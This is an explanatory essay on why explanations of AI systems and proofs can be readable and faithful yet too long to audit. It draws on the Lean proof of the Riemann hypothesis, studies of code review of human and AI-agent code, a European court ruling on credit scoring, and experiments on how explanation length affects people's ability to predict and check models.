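# Explanations that can be read but are too long to audit

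## What is the difference between an explanation that can be read and one that can be audited?

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of computer code. A day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct and left the mathematical community to explain its new ideas.

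So a complete and correct argument existed, in symbols that a trained person can read, and mathematicians still had to find out how it worked. An explanation can be too long or too tangled to understand even when every symbol in it is readable. People who worry about opaque AI are usually thinking of a different problem, a network full of numbers that mean nothing to anyone who looks at them. "Explanation" here means any text, program, proof or diagram that somebody offers to show why a system behaves as it does, or why a claim is true.

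Alpöge wrote the proof with the AI model Claude and, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published it in the language Lean instead of as a traditional paper in English. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small program inside it, the kernel, does the final check and accepts a step only if fixed rules of logic allow it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran several kernels on the code, and one that was written independently checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). No person could check the proof that fast, and anyone who could would want to learn more from it than whether it is correct.

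### Legible, faithful, understood, auditable

An explanation is *legible* if a trained reader can understand each line on its own. For example, any nurse can understand a fork in a diagnostic flow chart labelled "Diastolic blood pressure over 150". Legibility depends on the reader's training, so a flow chart can be legible however many forks it has.

An explanation is *faithful* if it is true to what the system does. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the letter to the applicant gives low income as the reason. The letter is short, clear and plausible, yet unfaithful, and the applicant could not discover that by reading it.

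A reader has *understood* an explanation when they can say why the pattern it describes holds, well enough to notice where it would stop holding. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death and gave lower scores to those who also had asthma. That rule is easy to read, and it accurately reflects both the model and the data. Patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. A reader who could follow the rule but didn't know why it held would not have foreseen this.

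An explanation is *auditable* if a person or team could check it in the time they realistically have and would probably find an error that mattered. A restaurant bill with twelve items is auditable because a diner who reads through it will notice a bottle of wine nobody ordered. If that bill were mixed in with a year of bills from every restaurant in the city, each line would still be readable, but the diner would not find the wine.

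Auditing does not always require understanding. The diner can check the bill against the order and the rules of arithmetic without knowing how the restaurant sets its prices. Proofs can be checked in the same way, since the rules of logic are fixed in advance. But the asthma rule involved no miscalculation, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have passed it. AI systems will often be more like the pneumonia model than like the bill, and then the auditor needs at least some understanding to recognise an error.

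Some philosophers would make understanding part of the definition of proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done this. They also note that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and small mistakes. Their complaint about understanding seems right, but it doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true, which the checkers settled. It is simpler to call Alpöge's code a proof that people do not yet understand.

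### How long it takes to read a model

The language model weights and source code that AI developers already publish are the extreme case of a faithful explanation that nobody can audit. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that control how a model turns an input into an output. Together with the code that runs them, they determine everything the model does. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) therefore count published weights and code as a completely faithful explanation, then compare its size with what a person can read.

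Take a model with 7 billion weights, which is very small by the standards of 2026, and store each weight in 8 bits. That makes 56 billion bits. For reading speed Suzuki and Wang assume 238 words a minute, a measured figure for English non-fiction, and 4.6 characters a word. This is about 1,095 characters a minute, or 575 million characters in a year of reading without sleep. They put it at roughly 4 billion bits a year, which corresponds to 7 bits a character. The time needed is then

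56 billion bits ÷ 4 billion bits a year = 14 years.

If each character takes 8 bits instead, the answer drops to about 12 years. Someone reading eight hours a day would need three times as long, or roughly 36 to 42 years.

Even this is generous, because it treats the weights as prose. Printed as whole numbers from 0 to 255, with a space after each, they would fill about 25 billion characters and take some 43 years to read day and night. The reader would also remember little of it. Suzuki and Wang gauge human memory by the world record for memorising pi, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. The weights hold about 240,000 times as much.

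Suzuki and Wang use the example to support the premise that people can interpret an explanation only if it is short, which they need for a more general theorem. They add that being short is not sufficient. The weights in the example are also hard to interpret individually, since even an expert can say little about what a weight of 37 contributes. The example therefore leaves open whether a model built from meaningful parts would have the same problem.

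### Simulatability

Lipton distinguishes between two properties, decomposability and *simulatability*. A model is decomposable if each of its parts can be described plainly. The models people usually propose as readable alternatives are lists of if-then rules and decision trees. In a decision tree, each fork is a question that can be described plainly, and the answers lead to a prediction. Simulatability is a person's ability to work out a model's output from its input and its explanation. In Lipton's strict version, the explanation is the model itself, so a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that people can disagree about how much time is reasonable, but because human cognition is limited, their answers might differ by only several orders of magnitude.

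By this test, a model's size can matter more than its type. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

A hypothetical network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, and a person with a calculator can work out its answer on one sheet of paper. By contrast, a full decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions on each path has 1,048,576 endpoints.

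Lipton also noticed that a tree can grow much faster than the work of making one prediction with it. Following one patient down the tree just described takes 20 questions, perhaps a minute or two. A person can therefore check any single decision but still be unable to check the whole tree. To find out whether it ever sends home a patient who needs surgery, they would have to examine a million paths, unless the tree's structure lets them skip most of them.

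This is at best a weak defence of neural networks. A person could simulate the 13-parameter toy network and reproduce its answers perfectly without knowing why they come out as they do, because no individual parameter has to mean anything. And the networks people want explained have billions of parameters.

### Three causes of failure

The most obvious cause is that there is too much to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a web page that maps Alpöge's code, gives the total as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line a second, without stopping to sleep or think, would take 201 days. In principle, about 200 readers could get through the code in a day, provided each could judge a share of it without knowing what was in the others.

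Readers who can follow each part of an explanation often still cannot audit it part by part, because some parts depend on distant ones. A Lean file imports other files and uses their definitions and results. The longest chain of imports in the Riemann code is 203 files long, and splitting the audit among 200 people does not shorten it. A reader of the last file may be relying on something 202 files back, which they must either read or take on trust.

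The same problem can arise in a model small enough to print on a card. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so the weights look like plain statements about the world. Lipton points out that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine. The line "Vaccinated: higher risk" is easy to read, but nobody can tell what it means without knowing what else is in the model.

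An explanation can also be clear line by line without making clear why its conclusion holds. For example, one proof that every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes is a list of 49 lines: 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, and so on up to 100 = 3 + 97. A schoolchild can audit it in a few minutes. The list proves the claim, but it doesn't show why the pattern holds or whether it continues at 102.

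McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, writes that no human has read the Riemann code through, and quotes a remark that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard made to The Register: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". We might still not know why after reading all of the code, since a person can read all 49 lines of the list of sums and not learn the reason.

### A refused phone contract

European judges have had to make a similar distinction in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles a person in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK received a score that suggested very good credit and a statement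 that the company had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. This explanation was short and easy to read, but the Vienna court that handled the case saw clear signs that it contradicted the profiling behind the refusal.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data count as the same. The expert also said the company should give her a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after her own, so that she could verify this information.

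The question then went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered it on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a company cannot meet its duty to explain by merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the decision in detail, because neither would be a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The second rejection is more revealing, because an account of every step leaves nothing out and the judges still found it insufficient.

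The company must instead describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data went into the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, says she must also be able to understand how they were used. Because of the word "actually", the description must be faithful to how the decision was made. The judges suggested that it might suffice to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result, and they did not accept the complexity of the process as an excuse for explaining nothing. They reasoned that the regulation gives people a right to contest such decisions, and that a person who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot contest it.

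Contesting one decision is a smaller task than auditing a scoring system, however. If CK learns that a different address would have got her the contract, she can use that to contest the decision, but she still knows very little about how the system treats everyone else. She also cannot tell from a short explanation whether it is faithful, and the Vienna court had thought that only the expert's longer list would let anyone verify that. The Court of Justice did require a company that says disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the disputed information to a better-equipped reader, either the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer may see. The judgment does not require this body to check the explanation against the program.

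## How much code can a person check?

Programmers have checked one another's code for errors for decades, and researchers have measured how well they do it. In a code review, a developer sends a change to colleagues, who read and comment on it before it goes into the program. Trained reviewers can read every line, so illegible code does not explain the errors they miss.

### Reading speed and missed defects

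SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer has about seven seconds for each line. In a study that ended in May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco used SmartBear's product for ten months to review every change to a conferencing system, about 2,500 reviews in all. According to SmartBear's own summary on CMCrossroads, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines in reviews of more than 200 lines.

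These limits are probably less precise than they look. Nobody planted errors in Cisco's code, so nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. A large change may also contain fewer errors per line to begin with, for example because much of it is routine. In a personal blog post about the full study, Conley notes that SmartBear did not fully trust the defects logged in its tool, so it took its figures from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Reviewers also differed widely in how long they spent on the same code.

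At Google, reviewers stayed far below these limits. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million changes from January 2014 to July 2016, well before AI agents wrote code there. The median change modified 24 lines, which would take about three minutes to read at 500 lines an hour, and had one reviewer. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. They valued the practice, but of 44 who were asked about one recent change each, only two said the review comments had found a bug.

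That may only mean that most small changes have no bugs in them. But Microsoft's reviewers were also finding fewer defects than they hoped to. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers there, and 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. The researchers also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% were about defects, while twice as many suggested improvements to things like readability. The defects were mostly small slips in logic, such as a wrong condition, and just six of the 570 comments raised a high-level problem. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found something similar in 32 industrial and student reviews, where 75% of the defects did not affect the software's visible behavior.

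According to Bacchelli and Bird, reviewers often don't understand the change well enough to find anything deeper. This was the difficulty that the 17 developers and testers they observed and interviewed named most clearly. The programmers in the survey said that finding defects takes more understanding than any other part of a review, and 91% of them said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. One explained that even a small change to unfamiliar code can require reading much more code than the change itself. Google's review tool suggests reviewers who have recently worked on the same files, so Google's figure of 24 lines is a poor guide to how much someone new to the code could check.

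Measuring how many errors reviewers miss requires planting some. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants, most of them software developers, a change of five short files with two errors in it. The change was at most 315 lines long, within SmartBear's upper limit. One error was in a discount rule. According to the description above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the condition was "greater than 2", so customers at level 2 got no discount. When that file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the error, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the other error, a missing instruction in a list of shipping costs, the difference was smaller and could easily be chance.

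Only 26 of the 106 participants found both planted errors, and 30 found neither. As in a normal review, they did not know in advance that the code contained errors. Afterwards, about three quarters said that the position of the file had made no difference to them.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) from 182 real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the files that reviewers saw first, 56.7% were later part of a bug fix, against 61.5% of the files in thirtieth place. The difference is small, and a later bug fix doesn't prove that a more attentive reviewer would have caught the bug. The size of a pull request had a larger effect on attention. Each additional file lowered any given file's odds of getting a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by roughly 60%.

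Two of their other results should make us cautious about simple limits on size. Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs. Very small ones had a higher rate, perhaps because they give the reviewer too little context. Files that drew more comments were also no less likely to need fixing later, so a manager who counts comments to see whether people are reviewing carefully is not measuring how many bugs they prevent.

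### Delocalized plans

To check a line of code, a reader has to know what it is for. Usually the lines around it make that obvious. If a program sets a total to zero, then repeatedly reads in a number and adds it to the total, most programmers will see at once that it is computing a sum. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) used the word "plan" for a technique like this for carrying out a programmer's intention. A *delocalized plan* has its lines in different parts of the program. Letovsky and Soloway argued that readers are less likely to recognise this kind of plan, because they tend to guess a line's purpose from nearby lines.

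They filmed six professional programmers who thought aloud while adding a feature to a small database of personnel records. The program had about 300 lines in 15 routines, and the new feature had to restore a record the user had deleted earlier in the same session. One programmer used the existing delete routine as a template. One line in it added 1 to a counter, which according to the documentation held the number of changes made to the database during the session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," the programmer said, and copied the line.

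The program counted changes so that another routine could save the database at the end of the session only if the counter was not zero. Restoring a deleted record undoes a change, so the new routine should have subtracted 1. As written, it made the program save the database when there was nothing new to save.

This error did little harm, but it shows that a competent programmer can have a readable line and accurate documentation and still be unable to check the line. Letovsky and Soloway thought the programmer would have got it right after seeing the line in the other routine, but nothing nearby pointed to that routine. Another line in the same program had no effect, and none of the programmers who studied the program in detail noticed.

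We can't estimate how often such failures happen from six people. But the whole program was short enough for a single review under SmartBear's limits, so its length is unlikely to have been the main problem. In the Riemann code, a file can depend on another 202 files back, so a plan can be spread out much more widely.

In ordinary code, the difficulty caused by structure is hard to separate from the difficulty caused by length. A 2026 conference paper, *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study*, compared earlier measures of how hard code is to understand with the number of lines in each method (a named block of code that does one job). The measures correlated strongly with length, so some earlier findings attributed to complexity may have been due to length.

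Letovsky and Soloway proposed adding a note to the documentation saying that the program uses the counter to decide whether to save the file. The note would have made the documentation slightly longer, but a programmer who read it would not have had to search the other 14 routines or guess. Letovsky and Soloway had not yet tested whether such notes work, and a note can be wrong.

### How long would 17 million lines take?

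Suppose an auditor reads at 500 lines an hour, SmartBear's upper limit, and works 2,000 hours a year, which is 50 weeks of 40 hours. The Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, would then take

17,000,000 lines ÷ 500 lines an hour = 34,000 hours = 17 years.

The last column of the table assumes that the auditor has other work and reviews for 3.2 hours a week, as the developers at Google did.

| Lines of code | Hours of reading | Full time | At 3.2 hours a week |
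|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | half a week | 6 weeks |
| 300,000 | 600 | 15 weeks | nearly 4 years |
| 17 million | 34,000 | 17 years | over 200 years |

Even the full-time figures are too low. They are based on someone reading carefully for eight hours a day, but SmartBear advised reviewers to stop after 90 minutes at most. They also include only one reading, but three quarters of the participants in Fregnan's experiment missed at least one of two errors in about 300 lines.

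An auditor must also spend time finding the right lines to read. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers at two Chinese companies for 3,148 working hours. The developers spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigation and 5% on editing code. Comprehension here includes reading documents and web pages as well as code, and the recording software estimated it partly from signs such as a drifting mouse. For each hour of comprehension, the developers spent about 25 minutes on navigation. If an auditor of the Riemann code needed the same proportion, the audit would take 24 years instead of 17.

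The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of lines. A program with 15 routines has 105 pairs of routines that might affect each other, and one with 150 routines has 11,175. Most pairs in a real program don't interact, but a reader who doesn't know which ones do has to find out, which the programmer with the counter failed to do. More readers would finish sooner, but the two halves of a delocalized plan may go to different people. A single reader would have to remember in year 17 what a file read in year 1 was for. Limits on working memory, covered in the next section, make it hard to hold even a few such facts at once.

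Two programs of the same length can therefore differ a great deal in how much time and working memory a given reader needs to check them. Xia and colleagues examined the causes of 200 sessions in which a developer had spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something. Missing or inadequate comments played a part in 46% of the sessions, meaningless names in 38%, and very long classes or methods in 32%. In one case, a method opened five files and read them with objects named "br1" to "br5", and a developer kept going back to the definitions to see which was which. Better names would have saved that developer time without making the code any shorter.

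How much code a person can check also depends on the person. Senior developers in the study spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones. An estimate in lines per hour is therefore useful mainly for ruling out possibilities, such as someone reading the Riemann code from beginning to end. It can't establish that someone who read 10,000 lines in 20 hours had audited them.

### Code that no colleague wrote

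In most of the studies so far, a person had written the code and could answer questions about it. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers at Microsoft asked such questions, sometimes at the author's desk. AI coding agents now write entire pull requests, and the developer who submits one may not have read all of it.

Earlier studies disagree on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's, as Agarwal, Miller and colleagues note in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that larger changes needed more review effort, measured by the number of reviews and comments. It also found that agents' pull requests tended either to go straight into the program or to go through repeated failed revisions.

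People may reject some agent code without really auditing it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier work in which developers accepted ("merged") larger agent changes into the program less often than smaller ones. In one of those studies, most of the rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines. Rejecting a change unread is a reasonable way for a busy maintainer to save reading time, and it lets no errors through, but it only works for code that the project can do without.

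Agarwal and colleagues also studied how closely people review the agent code they accept. In their sample of public GitHub projects, developers merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less, even per line changed. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

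Fast merging alone is weak evidence of carelessness. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging on average for every agent it examined, although the difference was negligible for Devin. It suggests that developers may give OpenAI's Codex simpler and better-defined tasks, which need less review.

In Agarwal and colleagues' data, more than half of the agent pull requests that developers merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the level for human code, about 14%. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

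The stricter count seems better for auditing. When a person writes code and a colleague reviews it, two people have read it, but at most one has if an agent writes it and only the developer who asked for it looks at it. That developer may have mainly checked whether the program runs.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' code across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical pull request did not get smaller. Approval of human code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. The paper interprets the change as people approving by habit under a growing workload.

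A later study of the same question, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approvals rose with experience, but it did not find the expected shift to lower-effort comments. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. Approval rates can't show which explanation is right, and Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that comment counts can't either. Somebody would have to count the errors in the code that reviewers approved.

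There is a little evidence that developers who read AI-written code more carefully less often accept code that later turns out to have a bug. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports this correlation among volunteers in a single country who were already comfortable with AI tools. Careful readers may also be better at giving instructions, or may choose easier tasks.

Developers who let AI write their code seem to understand less of it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Shen and Tamkin, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Learners who could use an AI assistant scored about 50% on a comprehension test, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. Within the AI group, those who had the assistant write the code scored below 40%, while those who used it to ask about concepts scored above 65%. The learners who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn,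 so asking questions may not be the reason they scored higher. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also concludes that coding agents make programmers more productive but harm their understanding.

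## Do shorter explanations help people predict and check a model?

In experiments, people predict what a model will do faster, and sometimes more accurately, when its explanation is short. There is much less evidence that a short explanation helps them notice when the model is wrong. An explanation can also make people feel that they understand a model better without making them better at either task.

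### Working memory and chunks

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as the running total in a long sum. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in it. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to about four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

Miller and Cowan were counting *chunks*, which are groups of symbols that a person treats as one item. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of CIAFBINSA. Nine separate letters are hard to remember, but anyone who knows the American agencies can remember CIA, FBI and NSA. The number of symbols in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a reader can hold in mind. An experienced programmer may remember three lines of code as "a sum", while a beginner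 has to keep track of each line. The developer in the last section who kept looking up "br1" to "br5" had five meaningless names to remember, which is more than Cowan's limit.

People can still use an explanation with more than four chunks, because they can look back at the page. We should expect the extra length to slow them down first, and to cause mistakes mainly when they run out of time or patience.

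### Rules about aliens

Narayanan and colleagues tested explanations about the tastes of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each explanation was a list of if-then rules. For example, if it rains at the weekend, an alien is sad, and if an alien is sad, it wants certain foods. Participants read some facts about an alien and a recommended meal, then decided whether the meal fitted the rules. Another version of the experiment used medicines instead of food. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452. Almost everyone they excluded had failed the practice questions.

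People took 3 to 4 seconds longer for each additional line, so ten lines took about half a minute longer than two. Each new concept, such as "sad" in the example, added about 8 seconds in the food version and 5 in the medicine version. Repeating the same term in more lines added only about 2 seconds. Accuracy changed little. In the medicine version, people were slightly less accurate with longer lists but slightly more accurate with more new concepts, perhaps because the concepts made them concentrate.

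*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment by the same team. It also asked people to choose a suitable meal themselves, and to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The team recruited 900 people and analysed responses from 367. This time each new concept added about 6 seconds and each line only about 1 second, while repeated terms had no significant effect. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but people were slower and less accurate when they had to say whether changing a fact would change the answer than when they only had to choose a meal.

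In both experiments, some explanations defined a concept and gave it a name, while others spelled it out in full wherever it applied. People took 8 to 15 seconds longer with the named concepts, even though each line was simpler. The researchers had expected the names to save time.

This may be consistent with the idea that chunks make reading easier, because "CIA" is only a chunk for someone who already knows it. Participants saw new definitions with each alien and used them for only one question. Some of the names were also arbitrary. In one explanation, "windy" meant that the alien was coughing or checking the news. An engineer who uses the same well-chosen term every day might save a lot of time with it. Lage and colleagues suggest studying whether familiarity matters.

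### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured simulatability, or how well people can work out a model's output themselves. They used three kinds of small model: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that turns its total into a yes or no), and a tiny neural network.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people online, guided them through the arithmetic, and asked what the answer would be if one input were slightly different. The table gives the share of the 930 analysed participants who answered correctly. Guessing would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

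| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Even with this guidance, 40% of the participants got the tiny network's answer wrong.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model needed to reach its answer, such as comparing two numbers or looking one up. A path through five forks of a decision tree took 17 operations, and a path through ten took 32. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Their abstract reports that accuracy fell as well, but the trend was clear only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. But only the neural networks were that large, so the type of model may have caused the difficulty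 instead.

### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could predict a model's answer and, separately, whether they noticed when it was wrong. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants had a model that used two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, while others had one that used eight. Some could see the weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only its prediction. All versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in what people did came from how the researchers presented the model.

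People who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

To test whether they could catch a mistake, participants were shown the model's estimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars to its estimate. People who could see the weights could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who could not see the weights. The number of features seemed to make little difference.

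The second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. The effect did not appear in the third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It appeared again in the fourth, but not among people who read a red notice saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the additional information overloaded people. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights should fit easily into working memory. It seems more likely that the weights distracted people from the apartment. If so, shortening the explanation further would help less than warning people about unusual cases or requiring them to make their own estimate first.

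### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations can help people catch errors if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. With easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. With harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation. They accepted fewer still when the explanation was easier to follow, or when a correct answer earned them more money.

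Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

By this account, length matters because a longer explanation takes a given reader more time and working memory to check. A long explanation can still be useful if the task would be harder without it, while a short explanation may not help with the part the reader needs to check. For example, knowing that a model adds $350,000 for each bathroom doesn't make it much easier to tell what a third bathroom is really worth in a one-bedroom apartment.

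### Longer answers from language models

Readers seem to find longer explanations from language models more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated how likely it was that a model had answered a question correctly. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. Some answers came with no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

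People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no reasons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% could easily be chance.

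The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were more informative than this, picking out the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases where the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, people's judgments were noticeably better, and a few accurate words about uncertainty helped them more than another 80 words of reasons.

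This experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. More recent experiments mostly compare different kinds of explanation, which often differ in length too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave groups of 25 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. One group saw the full reasoning that the model wrote before answering, and another saw a summary of it.

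| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. That result is more favorable to reasoning traces than the paper's conclusion that they are persuasive without being informative. Showing a summary instead was not clearly better. People who saw arguments on both sides, an approach related to the AI debates in a later section, accepted the smallest share of wrong answers. But each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be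 due to chance.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made people slower. By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People got 72.5% right with a language model's explanation and 48.5% with only its prediction, while the model alone got 60%. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains the information needed to check an answer. Even so, people corrected fewer than half of the model's wrong answers.

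Readers find some errors much harder to spot than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people whether a model's written reasoning about a moral question contained an error. 69% of readers reported an error when the researchers had planted a contradiction, and 66% did when they had planted an invented detail, but only 39% did when they had removed an important step. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% still reported an error, so some of the 39% were probably guessing.

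Park and colleagues did not vary length, but their result suggests a risk in shortening explanations. The easiest way to shorten one is to leave something out, and readers are bad at noticing what is missing.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are also bad at judging how well they understand something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants lowered their ratings after writing out how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People can mistake familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it works until they try to explain it.

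People can find an explanation of an AI system's answer helpful even when it doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people found one-sided arguments for an answer helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, but the group that saw them also accepted the highest share of wrong answers. People found the full reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time, although the group that saw it tied for the most accurate judgments.

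In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their own understanding of a model after reading explanations written by a language model. Some finished in 5 minutes and others took more than 35, but the time they took was almost unrelated to their ratings. Such ratings don't measure whether people could predict the model or catch its errors.

The feeling that an explanation makes sense can be right. In the LSAT experiment, the explanations people rated clearest also helped them most. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who had to find errors in a model's reasoning, complained that long reasoning was repetitive and badly organised, and they may well have been right. But when an auditor says an explanation makes sense, it is still worth asking them to predict what the system will do in a case they haven't seen.

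### Small tasks and lay participants

Most of these participants were laypeople working online for a few dollars, and an expert auditing a real system might do much better. Experts know more chunks, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that data scientists or specialists in a field might behave differently. Professional auditors also have stronger reasons to be careful than the participants in the study by Palod and colleagues, who earned 25 cents for a correct judgment, and the maze experiments suggest that stronger incentives would matter.

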